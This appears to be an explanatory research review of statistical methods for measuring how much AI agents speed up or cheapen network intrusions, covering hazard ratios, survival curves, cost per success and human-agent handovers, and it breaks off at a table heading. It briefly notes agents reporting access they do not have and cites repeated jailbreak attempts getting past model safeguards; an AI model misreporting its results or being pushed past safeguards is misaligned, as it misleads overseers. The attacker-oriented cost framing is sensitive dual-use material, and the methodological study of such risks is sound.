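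Under proportional hazards, one survival curve is the other raised to the power of the hazard ratio, so a hazard ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many attempts succeed. If 60% of solo attempts succeed by hour 8, doubling the hazard leaves 0.4² = 16% of targets uncompromised, which raises the success rate to 84%. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of compromises, not the number of attempts. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) calculates that a medical trial needs about 510 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.75 with 90% power. The same formula gives 88 events for a hazard ratio of 2, while the invented study had only nine compromises.

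When researchers measure time in an agent's steps instead of minutes, many events fall on the same step. They can then model the chance of the event at each step with logistic regression. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used such a model, along with survival curves and restricted means, for episodes of up to 20 steps. The event was the agent's first "claim", which ended the episode, but the same method would work for a compromise.

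An accelerated-failure-time model treats the effect of AI as a change in the speed of the whole process. If S₀ is the survival curve for people alone, the curve for the team arm is

S₁(t) = S₀(t/φ),

where φ is the time ratio. With φ = 0.5, the team arm reaches 10%, 30% or any other share of compromises in half the time. This is the closest match to what most people mean by "twice as fast", but a single φ has to fit at every percentile. Many versions of the model also assume a particular family of curves, often the Weibull family,

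S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Within this family the hazard ratio equals φ^(−k). Halving every time therefore produces a hazard ratio of 1.4 when k is 0.5, 2 when k is 1, and 4 when k is 2. Two studies could find exactly the same gain in speed and report very different hazard ratios.

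The difference in restricted mean time is the area between the two survival curves up to a chosen time limit, which was 36 minutes in the invented study. It requires no assumption about the shape of either curve. But the result depends on the limit, so anyone who sets the limit after seeing the curves can choose one that favors a particular attacker.

| Result | What it assumes, besides harmless censoring | What a researcher can then write |
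|---|---|---|
| Log-rank test, small p-value | Nothing about shape, but the test can miss differences that change direction | The arms' survival curves differ |
| Hazard ratio of 2 | The ratio is the same at every moment | Attempts still in progress succeed at twice the rate |
| Time ratio of 0.5 | One factor rescales all times | The arm reaches any given share of compromises in half the time |
| Restricted mean 36 minutes lower at 8 hours | Nothing about shape | Over the first eight hours, a target stays uncompromised for 36 minutes less on average |

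### An agent and a person whose curves cross

Suppose an agent compromises half its targets, at times spread evenly over the first hour, and none after that. A person attacks similar targets with a constant hazard of 0.115 per hour. After two hours, the agent leads by 50% to about 20%. The person overtakes the agent just after hour 6 and leads by 60% to 50% at hour 8.

The agent still has the lower restricted mean over eight hours, at 4.25 hours compared with 5.24 for the person. It compromises half its targets after an average of 30 minutes, and the other half count as eight hours each, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.25. The person compromises more targets but takes much longer to compromise most of them.

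The agent's hazard is 4.4 times the person's at the start, rises to 8.7 times by the end of the first hour, and then drops to zero. No single ratio describes this pattern, but software for the Cox model will still output one. The table shows what that ratio would be for two large arms of equal size under three session limits, if the person could continue at the same rate for as long as necessary.

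| Session limit | Agent: share compromised | Person: share compromised | Restricted mean, agent and person | Hazard ratio, agent to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 20% | 1.25 and 1.79 hours | 3.3 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 60% | 4.25 and 5.24 hours | 1.06 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 84% | 8.25 and 7.33 hours | 0.64 |

The attackers are the same in every row, but the agent looks either three times as dangerous as the person or less dangerous, depending only on when the researchers stop watching. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* explains that without proportional hazards, the Cox estimate depends on the study's censoring pattern, which makes it hard to apply to other settings. The eight-hour ratio of 1.06 may be the most misleading of the three, because it makes two attackers with very different time patterns look nearly equal.

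The log-rank test also fails here because the agent's early lead and later standstill cancel out. With 100 attempts per arm, the agent would have about 50 compromises against 48.5 expected, giving a p-value near 0.8. A test of the difference in restricted means on the same data would give about 0.04. The ranking by restricted mean also depends on the time limit, and reverses at about 13 hours. But a restricted mean is reported with its limit, so the reader can see what period it covers.

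The time ratio works better than the hazard ratio, but only for success rates that both attackers reach. The agent needs 12 minutes to compromise 10% of its targets and an hour to compromise 50%, whereas the person needs 55 minutes and just over six hours. The agent is thus between four and a half and six times as fast up to the 50% mark. Beyond that there is no time ratio, because the agent never compromises more than half of its targets.

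Royston and Parmar cite IPASS, a cancer trial in which the survival curves crossed because the patients included groups that responded differently to treatment. Targets could divide in a similar way, with an agent quickly breaking into those that have a familiar weakness and failing on the others. A comparison at one chosen time would then be hardly safer than a hazard ratio. *Methods for non-proportional hazards in clinical trials* warns that the difference at other times may be much larger or smaller, or even in the opposite direction. Publishing both curves avoids this problem.

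### Targets that an arm will never compromise

An ordinary survival model assumes that every target would fall eventually. A mixture cure model drops this assumption. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and will never relapse. If a share π of targets is out of an attacker's reach, the survival curve is

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t),

where S_u is the survival curve for the targets within reach. The model separates two effects that a success rate or a hazard ratio mixes together. AI might bring more targets within reach, which lowers π, or it might speed up attacks on targets that were already within reach, which changes S_u. For the agent in the example, π is 50% and the targets within reach take half an hour on average.

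It is hard to tell an impossible target from a slow one. The agent's curve stays flat for seven hours, which is fairly good evidence that the remaining targets are impossible for it. With 100 attempts, 50 would run for those seven hours without a success, so the hazard on those targets is probably below 1% per hour. This holds only if the agent was still trying, because an agent that stopped after an hour would produce the same flat line.

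The person's curve is much less informative. A constant hazard of 0.115 per hour implies that the person eventually compromises every target. If 20% of targets are instead beyond the person's ability and the rest have a hazard of 0.173 per hour, the model also gives 60% compromised by hour 8, and the two curves never differ by more than about three percentage points before then. A study of ordinary size could not distinguish them. But by hour 24, the first model predicts that 94% of targets have been compromised, and the second predicts 79%. If a curve is still dropping at the session limit, a cure model's estimate of the share of targets that will never be compromised is therefore mostly guesswork.

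It also matters whether the agent fails on the same targets every time. If 50% of targets are beyond its ability and it always succeeds on the rest, two runs per target would both succeed on 50% of targets. If every target is within reach but each run has a 50% chance of going wrong early, both runs would succeed on only 25% of targets, and at least one would succeed on 75%. The attacker can then retry failed targets, whereas in the first case a second run wastes money and the attacker would do better to hand the remaining targets to a person. A single run per target gives the same survival curve in both cases.

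Even a well-measured π applies only to the agent, tools and budget tested. GPT-5.5, for example, solved the sixth of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt once the token cap was removed. Some targets that seem impossible to compromise in one study may therefore be compromised in another that uses a different agent, different tools or a larger budget.

### Easy and hard targets in one curve

A pooled curve can mislead even if every target is eventually compromised and each target's hazard is constant. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) shows this with an imaginary medical trial in which half of the patients carry an unknown genetic risk factor. The same numbers can be used for hacking. Suppose half the targets are easy and half are hard. For people alone, the hazard is 0.25 per hour on easy targets and 0.05 on hard ones. AI doubles both, to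 0.5 and 0.1.

In the team arm, the pooled hazard starts at 0.3 per hour, the average of 0.5 and 0.1. The team tends to compromise the easy targets first, so hard targets make up a growing share of those that remain. By hour 5, only 12% of the remaining targets are easy and the pooled hazard is 0.15 per hour. The hazard on each target stays constant throughout, but the decline in the pooled hazard could be mistaken for the attackers getting tired or running out of ideas.

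The ratio between the arms' pooled hazards changes too. It starts at 2. At hour 5, easy targets make up 27% of those left for people working alone, against 12% in the AI arm. The larger share of easy targets raises the pooled hazard of people working alone, so the ratio is only 1.4. It later climbs back towards 2 as both arms run out of easy targets. AI therefore seems to lose much of its value after a few hours, although it doubles the hazard on every target throughout.

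This is the core of a long argument among statisticians over whether a hazard ratio measures a treatment's effect at all. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, credit Miguel Hernán, who wrote an influential commentary in 2010, with making the problem clear. A hazard ratio compares those who have survived so far in each group, and these survivors are generally no longer comparable, even if researchers randomised everyone at the start. According to *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025), Hernán argued that this bias could even make a harmful treatment look protective later on. If so, an AI tool that speeds up every attack could appear to slow down the late ones. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud,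 2025) lists two further complaints, that hazards are often not proportional and that the ratio for a whole population can differ from the ratio within each subgroup even when it is the same in all of them.

Bartlett and colleagues consider the hazard ratio a causal measure for a population, because it describes how the failure rate among survivors would differ if everyone received one treatment instead of the other. It does not describe the change in any individual's hazard. The same seems true for hacking. In the example, the rate of compromise among networks not yet compromised at hour 5 is 1.4 times as high with AI, but it would be false to say that AI makes an attack 1.4 times as fast after five hours. Bartlett and colleagues also suggest that survival probabilities or restricted means may be better for communicating results.

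They also mention accelerated-failure-time models as an alternative, and these work well on the same numbers. Since AI doubles every hazard and all the hazards are constant, every attack takes half as long, so the pooled curve for the team arm at time t equals the pooled curve for people alone at time 2t. The time ratio is 0.5 at every percentile and can be found from the curves without knowing which targets were easy. This requires AI to have the same proportional effect on easy and hard targets, which is a strong assumption. If AI helped only with the easy ones, no single time ratio would fit.

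The mix of targets can affect survival curves, but it can't create a false crossing in this way. If AI raises the hazard on every target at every moment, each target is at least as likely to have been compromised by any given time, and so is the average target. A real crossing, like the one between the agent and the person, must occur because the attackers are better at different things or at different times.

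The same mechanism appears in data from language models. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated tries at the same problem. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially. The paper confirmed this pattern for individual problems, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests on which attackers tried to get past a model's safeguards. But averaged over all the problems, progress was much slower and followed a power law, because a few problems with a tiny p accounted for most of the failures that remained after many tries. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which showed no power law because attackers eventually got past its safeguards on every request, leaving no long tail of very hard ones.

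### Repeated attempts on the same targets

Because the targets differ so much, ten attempts on one target give less information than one attempt on each of ten targets. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) cites another analysis of METR's data, in which all the runs of a given model on a given task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A standard formula for the effective number of attempts is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number per target and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same target. With ten attempts on each of ten targets and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 attempts give about as much information as 18 independent ones. Treating all 100 as independent in a log-rank test or Cox model would make the results look far more certain than they are.

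The same problem arises when each person makes several attempts. A strong hacker who attacks five targets contributes five fast times, but they are all evidence about one hacker. People also improve with practice, so if someone always attacks alone first and with AI second, the AI will seem more helpful than it is. Researchers can alternate the order to prevent this.

There are two main remedies. The simpler is to keep the ordinary estimate but calculate its uncertainty from whole clusters, for example by repeatedly drawing random sets of targets, each with all its attempts. Zhao resamples whole families of related tasks in this way. The alternative is a random-effects model, which statisticians call a frailty model when the outcome is a time. It gives each target its own multiplier:

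h(t) = u × h₀(t) × e^(βz),

where u is large for easy targets and small for hard ones. A second multiplier can represent the skill of each person. The hazard ratio then refers to attempts on the same target by the same kind of attacker, and this is a different quantity from the pooled ratio. A paper should make clear which of the two it reports.

Studies that send every arm against the same targets can use an even better method, stratification, which gives each target its own baseline hazard and compares attempts only with other attempts on that target. In the example with easy and hard targets, a stratified Cox model would recover the true ratio of 2. Stratification needs several attempts per target in each arm, though. It also can't help a study with only one target, like dos Santos's test on a single practice network, where extra runs would show only how variable the models are on that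 network.

### What shape do real intrusion times have?

Much of the older modelling assumes a constant hazard, which makes times to compromise exponentially distributed. The main support for this assumption comes from the experiment behind McQueen and colleagues' one-day figure. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) analysed attacks in which 12 pairs of students made 59 breaches. It divided the process into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. Breaches were much more likely in the standard attack phase than in the other two, and the times between breaches in that phase were close to exponential. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in the learning phase to luck.

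Even taken at face value, this is a hazard that starts low, rises once the attackers know what they are doing, and falls again when they run out of standard methods, so it is not constant from the first minute. If a study starts the clock when attackers first see the system, its times include the learning phase, and the first compromise will probably come after a delay. If AI mainly shortens that phase, as the RAND trial's stronger results on early questions might suggest, it would take a roughly fixed amount off everyone's time. The difference in restricted means would capture that shift, but a constant hazard ratio or a constant time ratio would not.

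The sample was also small. Even if all 59 breaches had fallen in the standard phase and had been independent, the researchers could have estimated the Weibull shape k only to within about 0.2. Breach times with a moderately rising or falling hazard would therefore also have looked exponential.

Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) covered about 203,000 malware intrusions on 261,757 computers and found that log-normal and Pareto distributions fit the data better than the exponential. Both have long tails, meaning that some computers went without an intrusion for far longer than the exponential's constant hazard would predict.

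The two findings are compatible because they measure different kinds of time. Jonsson and Olovsson measured how long determined attackers took to find the next breach in a system they were working on. Holm measured calendar time on computers in everyday use. Those times depend on how often malware arrived, what users clicked on and whether anyone detected the result, and for most of that time nobody may have been attacking the computer. Holm also pooled a wide variety of machines, and pooling alone can produce a long tail. If each computer has a constant hazard and these hazards vary according to a gamma distribution (a common choice for positive quantities), the pooled times follow a type of Pareto distribution exactly. The log-normal needs some further explanation, because its hazard rises at first, while the hazard for a pool of computers with constant hazards can only fall.

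Honeypots, decoy machines that exist only to attract attacks, provide a third kind of time. *Empirical Analysis and Statistical Modeling of Attack Processes based on Honeypots* (Kaâniche, Alata and colleagues, 2007) modelled the times between attacks on the five busiest of 14 honeypot sites. An exponential distribution fit poorly, but a mixture of Pareto and exponential distributions fit well. Attackers could only scan the decoys and send requests to fake services, so no decoy was compromised. The times therefore measure how often attackers arrive, not how long a break-in takes.

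No published study seems to have tested the shape of the time-to-compromise distribution for AI agents. The closest is *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which ran four models 100 times each against the same vulnerable machine. Among runs with at least one successful exploit, Claude's first success came at step 4.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Gemini was almost identical. GPT-4o-mini was slower and more variable, averaging 6.04 steps with a standard deviation of 1.95. A constant hazard with an average of four steps would have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so these times are far from exponential. The agents evidently followed much the same routine in every run, with almost no chance of success in the first three steps and near-certain success soon after.

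These figures come from one easy target, on which the first exploit took 15 to 30 seconds, and they compare only solvers. They leave out 31 of the Claude runs, most of which failed because of software errors before exploiting anything. Still, the pattern is a reason to be careful with times pooled over many targets, which might look exponential or long-tailed simply because the targets differ, even if an agent's time on any single target is nearly fixed.

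The debate about time horizons has the same problem, although there the hazard is the rate at which an agent fails. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposed a constant hazard, with a footnote warning that a mix of easier and harder tasks would make the hazard appear to fall. In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis put the Weibull shape below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. Zhao then proved that the curve of success against task length cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. If a curve of the kind METR fits is shallow enough, a suitable mix of task difficulty could produce it whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

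Zhao avoids this problem by using repeated runs. If the failure hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises as a task goes on, succeeding twice on the one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a task somewhat shorter than two hours. In METR's public data, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising one. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also notes that an apparent rise could instead mean that longer tasks are harder for an agent than their length suggests.

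A comparable test for hacking would need to run several attempts on each of many targets and record the time of each compromise and the reason any other attempt ended. AIRTBench already repeats runs on each challenge, so researchers could start with logs from benchmarks like it.

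## How is cost per successful intrusion calculated?

To calculate cost per success, researchers have to put a price on everything an arm used. If attempt i used aᵢ operator-hours at an hourly wage w, plus mᵢ dollars of compute, sᵢ of setup and vᵢ of checking, then

cost per success = Σ (w × aᵢ + mᵢ + sᵢ + vᵢ) / number of successes,

where the sum includes the failed attempts. Compute is the bill for running AI models. Setup covers expenses such as renting servers and configuring the agent, and checking is the work of confirming that a reported compromise is real.

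The table shows the calculation for the invented ten-attempt study, assuming a wage of $60 an hour, $20 of compute per team attempt, and no cost for setup or checking. In the last column, the operators spend only a fifth of the time attending to their agents and do other useful work for the rest.

| | People alone | Team arm, full attention | Team arm, one-fifth attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-hours | 68 | 62 | 12.4 |
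| Wages | $4,080 | $3,720 | $744 |
| Compute | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Successes | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Cost per success | $1,360 | $653 | $157 |
| Cost per success if failures are left out | $240 | $320 | $80 |

The fully attended team costs less than half as much per success as people working alone, but leaving out the failures makes it look a third more expensive. This is the same as the solver-only comparison, but in dollars instead of hours.

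The table also shows that the cost depends heavily on what counts as an operator-hour. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the value of AI output with the energy it uses, counts the time an expert spends waiting for AI output as working time. Doing the same here would give $653, while counting only active attention would give $157. The higher figure is right unless the operator can use the waiting time for something else, such as a second target, in which case the lower one is right.

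The calculation also assumes a wage. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, values each expert's hours at the median US wage for the occupation and notes that this probably understates the cost of its highly experienced experts. Nobody publishes a median wage for criminal hackers. One solution is to report hours and money separately, as *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends for studies of the time AI saves. People alone then use 22.7 operator-hours per success, and the team uses 10.3 operator-hours and $33 of compute. Readers can apply their own wage, and the team is cheaper at any wage above $2.70 an hour.

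Checking whether an intrusion succeeded is easy to overlook because a CTF does it automatically. Outside a CTF, an agent may report access that it doesn't have, and an operator who believes it will record a false success. Lijo ran an experiment on a similar problem, in which an AI reviewer checked financial briefs written by another model. About 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, at the experiment's prices, but let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Those errors added an average of 135 minutes per brief. A study that stopped counting when the reviewer finished would have recorded the saving but missed the added time.

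### From hazard to cost

An attempt that stops at the first compromise or at the session limit lasts, on average, for the restricted mean time. If every hour costs c, then

cost per success = c × restricted mean time / success rate.

For people alone, the cost per success is $60 × 6.8/0.3, or $1,360. In this study, nearly all of the team's saving comes from extra successes rather than speed. Doubling the success rate halves the cost per success, while shortening the average attempt from 6.8 to 6.2 hours cuts the remaining cost by only 9%.

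With a constant hazard h and a session limit L, the success rate is 1 − e^(−hL) and the restricted mean time is (1 − e^(−hL))/h. Dividing one by the other leaves

cost per success = c/h,

whatever the session limit. A longer session adds hours and successes in the same proportion. The 22.7 and 10.3 hours were doubtful as average times to compromise, but as hours per success they only describe what the arms spent and achieved within the session.

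Most attacks also have a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how long they last. Setup that costs K per attempt adds K/p to the cost per success, where p is the success rate. Longer sessions then become cheaper per success, because less setup is wasted on failed attempts. A one-time cost, such as building a harness, is divided by the number of successes in the whole campaign, so it adds less to the cost of each success as the attacker compromises more networks.

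A learning period has a similar effect. In Jonsson and Olovsson's study, student attackers made few breaches until they knew the system. If the first d hours never produce a compromise and the hazard is constant afterward, those hours are equivalent to a setup cost of c × d.

The next table compares these patterns. The first three rows use the person from the earlier example with crossing survival curves, who has a hazard of 0.1145 per hour. The last row uses the agent from the same example, which compromises half its targets in the first hour and none afterwards. An hour costs $60 in every row to make the rows comparable.

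| Attacker | 1-hour limit | 2-hour limit | 8-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, constant hazard | $524 | $524 | $524 |
| Same, with $200 of setup per attempt | $2,373 | $1,501 | $857 |
| Same, with one hour of learning instead | no successes | $1,079 | $633 |
| Agent, no successes after the first hour | $90 | $150 | $510 |

The agent appears barely cheaper than the person in the eight-hour column, but it costs about a sixth as much as the person when it stops after an hour. A study that keeps agents running until a time limit chosen for people will therefore overstate their cost to a sensible attacker, who would stop them sooner.

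### When to stop and start again

An attempt is worth continuing as long as the next success costs less than the average success so far. The next success at time t costs c/h(t), where c is the cost per hour and h(t) is the hazard. Just before the end of its first hour, the agent's hazard is 1 per hour, so the next success costs $60, compared with an average of $90. After that hour the hazard is zero, so further spending is wasted. Under this rule, an attacker with a constant hazard and some setup cost should never stop, because c/h is always below the average.

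After stopping, the attacker can either move on to a new target or start again on the same one. Computer scientists have studied the second choice for algorithms that use random numbers, where a run can get stuck through bad luck. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives the expected time to a solution when every run stops at a fixed cutoff and a new one begins:

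expected time = (1 − p)/p × cutoff + average time of the successful runs,

where p is the share of runs that succeed before the cutoff. With a one-hour cutoff, the agent's expected time is 1 × 1 + 0.5, or 1.5 hours. At $60 an hour this is $90, the same as its cost per success, because the ratio (1 − p)/p is the number of failures an attacker pays for with each success.

Restarts make no difference if times to compromise are exponential, help if they follow a Pareto distribution, and hurt if they are spread evenly over a fixed interval. By Lorenz's test, stopping at the median time and starting again is faster on average than waiting if the median is less than half the mean. For log-normal times, some cutoff always helps in theory, but the gain is marginal unless the times are widely spread. Restarts can still help with the long-tailed distributions in the paper when each run begins with a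 fixed delay, but they help less because every new run repeats the delay. The repeated delay probably matters more for an agent that starts each run with no memory of the last one than for a person, who remembers what the first attempt revealed.

Success rates under different token budgets provide some evidence that agents' hazards fall. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated these rates for two models on hacking tasks. Gains slowed markedly after about 150,000 tokens, and on the tasks that the models could solve, the vast majority of successes needed fewer than 2.5 million. But the results pool easy and hard tasks, and pooling alone could produce the slowdown. The slowdown is a good reason to move on to a new target, but it is a reason to restart on the same target only if the agent failed there through bad luck.

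Restarts can also distort comparisons between success rates. If the agent's runs on a target are independent, two one-hour runs raise its success rate from 50% to 75%, but its cost per success is still 1.5 agent-hours. Researchers who benchmark optimisation software have long used the same ratio for this reason. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) divide the effort spent in all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. A companion paper, also titled *COCO* (2016), observes that independent restarts tend to raise the success rate but generally leave the assessment unchanged, because the extra successes take more effort. Hansen and colleagues also warn that the ratio will probably be too pessimistic if the benchmark imposes the cutoff and fewer than half of the runs succeed, because it includes time on failed runs that a user might not have spent. The same warning applies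 to hacking studies.

### Any target or a particular one?

Suppose each attempt costs $10, and an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts on one network and 10% on another. Ten attempts on each network cost $200 in total and produce ten successes on average, so the pooled cost per success is $20. This figure applies to an attacker who divides attempts equally between the two networks, as a benchmark does. An attacker who is content with either network would attack only the first and pay about $11 per success on average, while one who needs the second would pay $100.

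*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of a correct answer separately for each problem rather than pooling them. It divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that the attempt succeeds. This assumes that attempts are independent, and the cost is infinite for a problem that the model never solves. To get a finite average over many problems, the paper uses the cheapest option for each one, including a human expert who it assumes is nearly always right. That assumption is reasonable for school mathematics but less so for hacking, where skilled people often fail too.

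The pooled cost and the average of the separate costs can also rank two arms differently, because the hardest targets dominate the average. In the example, the two networks' costs average $56, and nine-tenths of that comes from the hard network. For this reason, Hansen and colleagues average across different kinds of problem only on a logarithmic scale.

### Handing over from an agent to a person

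An attacker can use both an agent and a person. For example, the agent could work on each target for the first hour, and the person could then take over the unsolved ones until hour 8.

1. The agent compromises 50% of the targets.
2. The person has seven hours for each of the others and compromises 1 − e^(−0.1145 × 7), or 55%, of them. This adds 28% of all targets, for a total of 78%. The person alone would reach 60% in eight hours.
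3. The person spends an average of 4.8 hours on each target that the agent hands over, or 2.4 hours per target overall.
4. Dividing 2.4 hours by 78% gives 3.1 operator-hours per success, compared with 8.7 for the person alone.

With labor at $60 an hour and compute at $20 per target, each success costs about $212 instead of $524, because the person gets into more networks and does about a third of the work for each.

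This calculation assumes independence, meaning that the targets the agent failed on are no harder for the person than the others. They could easily be harder, since a target without a familiar weakness is likely to be hard for both. If the person's hazard on those targets is only half as high, the success rate is 67% and each success takes 4.3 operator-hours. The hazard after the handover may also be higher than for someone starting from scratch, because an agent that has mapped the network and found a few passwords spares the person some of the learning period.

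*GDPval* uses nearly the same calculation for office work. A model produces a document, an expert reviews it, and if it isn't good enough the expert does the task from scratch. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's cost, R is the cost of the review, w is the share of tasks on which graders prefer the model's work, and H is the expert's cost for the whole task. On average H was $361 and R was $86. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert if only its own bill counted. With w at 39%, adding the review and the repeated work reduced this to 1.18 times cheaper. The older GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the whole process more expensive than not using AI.

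Hacking differs from office work mainly in R. An attacker can see immediately that a login works, whereas an expert needed 109 minutes to judge a document. If the review in *GDPval* cost nothing, trying GPT-5 once would be only 1.6 times cheaper than using the expert, who would still have to redo 61% of the tasks. Letting the model retry until it succeeded would be about 185 times cheaper than using the expert. Cheap checking is thus valuable to an attacker mostly because it makes retries cheap. However, the 185 figure assumes that attempts are independent, so that GPT-5 still has a 39% chance on a task it has already failed ten times.

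*GDPval*'s results suggest that failure is not independent of task length. Models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so the tasks that return to the expert are longer than average. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average human cost therefore understates the cost of redoing them. Lijo notes that the calculation can also overstate the cost, because a failed document may need only a small correction. Allowing for anything from a correction that takes no time to a complete redo, Lijo estimates that GPT-5 speeds up these tasks by between 1.1 and 3.6 times. Even the upper figure is far below the 90 times implied by the model's running time alone, because the expert still reviews every document.

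### Average cost and marginal cost

In the handover example, the average success costs $212. The agent's successes cost $40 each in compute, while the person's extra successes cost $524 each in wages, the same as if the person had worked alone on random targets. An attacker deciding whether to hire the person should look at the $524 marginal cost, because the average makes the person seem much cheaper.

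The same gap appears in mid-2026 tests of current models on Cybench, a benchmark of CTF challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 76% of attempts with a spending cap of $0.80 each and 86% with a cap of $2.10. The extra solves cost about three times as much as the average solve, because failed attempts also ran longer under the higher cap. The gain from extra spending varied widely by model. Spending more than $0.80 per attempt raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 56% to 74%, but added less than three percentage points for GPT-5.5, which solved most challenges for less than that amount. The figures for the lower cap come from replaying finished runs and counting a run as failed once its spending passed $0.80. An agent told it had only $0.80 might have worked differently.

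A low average cost per success can also hide a low success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.42 per solve on Cybench, with a success rate of 9.4%. It refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved the other 11. Refusals use few tokens, so they add little to the total cost. About two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the account for security work, the same model solved 87%. Other conditions may have changed between the runs, but the first result clearly reflects access more than ability. For an attacker without a verified account, the $0.42 figure is useful only if the few challenges the model accepts include the one the attacker needs solved. Reports of cost per success should therefore always include the success rate and the number of refusals.

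A third mistake is to divide the cost of several passes by the average number of solves in one pass. The 117 attempts were three passes through 39 challenges, and they produced 11 solves, an average of 3.7 per pass. Dividing the total cost by 3.7 instead of 11 makes each solve look three times as expensive as it was. The $0.42 figure may contain this error, in which case each solve cost about $0.14. If every model made three passes, the error wouldn't change their ranking, but it would distort a comparison with a person who tried each challenge once.

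### How uncertain is the ratio?

Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, so there were no successes from which to calculate a cost per success. Erol and colleagues would call the cost infinite, and Hansen and colleagues leave it undefined. Both approaches give the same result for ten failed attempts as for ten thousand, although ten thousand failures would be much stronger evidence that the attack is expensive.

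A lower bound on cost per success does distinguish them. When an event has not occurred in n independent tries, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Lijo uses this rule to work out how many flawless drafts a model must produce before people can stop checking its work. A similar rule applies to hours of effort. If ten people each attack for eight hours, nobody gets in, and the hazard is constant, then the hazard is below about 3/80 per hour. Each success would therefore take at least about 27 hours on average, or $1,600 at $60 an hour. With 100 people, the bound would be $16,000.

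Cost per success is unreliable when it is based on only a few successes. Hansen and colleagues point out that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15, even though the cost per success is finite for one and undefined for the other. Researchers usually measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap. For an arm with ten attempts, they draw ten at random from those attempts, allowing repeats, calculate the cost per success, and repeat this thousands of times. The 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

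In the invented study, the interval for the team arm runs from about $370 to $1,530. The interval for people alone starts at about $540 and has no upper end, because the chance that a resample contains none of the three successes is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and the interval leaves out only the highest 2.5% of resamples. Discarding the resamples without successes would give a finite but misleading upper end. The two intervals overlap over most of the team's range, so the study is too small to show that the team is cheaper, even though the estimates differ twofold. When there are several attempts per target, the bootstrap should draw whole targets, as with survival curves.

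Medical researchers have the same problem when they divide the extra cost of a treatment by its extra benefit. *Protocol for the PINCER trial*, the plan for a trial of ways to reduce medical errors, uses a bootstrap because such a ratio may not have a finite mean or variance. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* discusses Fieller's method, which uses a formula to calculate a confidence interval. That interval can also be unbounded when the difference in benefit is close to zero, and the paper treats this as an accurate reflection of how little can be learned about the ratio from the data.

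Dividing successes by cost, rather than cost by successes, avoids division by zero and gives an arm without any successes a score of zero. People alone achieve 0.74 successes per $1,000 (interval 0 to 1.9), and the team achieves 1.53 (interval 0.7 to 2.7). These intervals contain the same information as before. Successes per $1,000 is therefore the safer measure for a table that includes weak attackers, while dollars per success is easier to compare with what an intrusion is worth.

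Both are single numbers that depend on when the attempts stopped. A cost-success curve shows the share of attempts that succeed within each budget, counting every failure in the denominator. Hansen and colleagues plot their results this way, with computing effort as the budget. In the invented study, if the team buys its $20 of compute at the start of each attempt, a budget of $130 per attempt gives people alone one success in ten and the team none. At $360 each has three successes, and at $480 the team has six while people alone still have three. An attacker who can spend only $360 on each target would therefore get no more successes by adding the agents, although the eight-hour totals make the team look half as expensive.

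## Do people working with AI agents break in faster?

In the invented study, operators with agents were slightly faster than people working alone once their failures were included. Real studies mostly suggest the same, but none seems to have timed people alone, agents alone and the two together on the same targets. Some tested chatbots instead of agents, and several speed figures leave out everyone who failed.

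RAND's trial is the only randomised comparison, and its follow-up ran an agent on the same challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* has the largest data set, which comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest held in November 2025. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, researchers at William & Mary and IBM gave agents the same challenges as student teams at a live contest. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows a single student who used an agent.

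| Study | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone | Failures in the speed figure |
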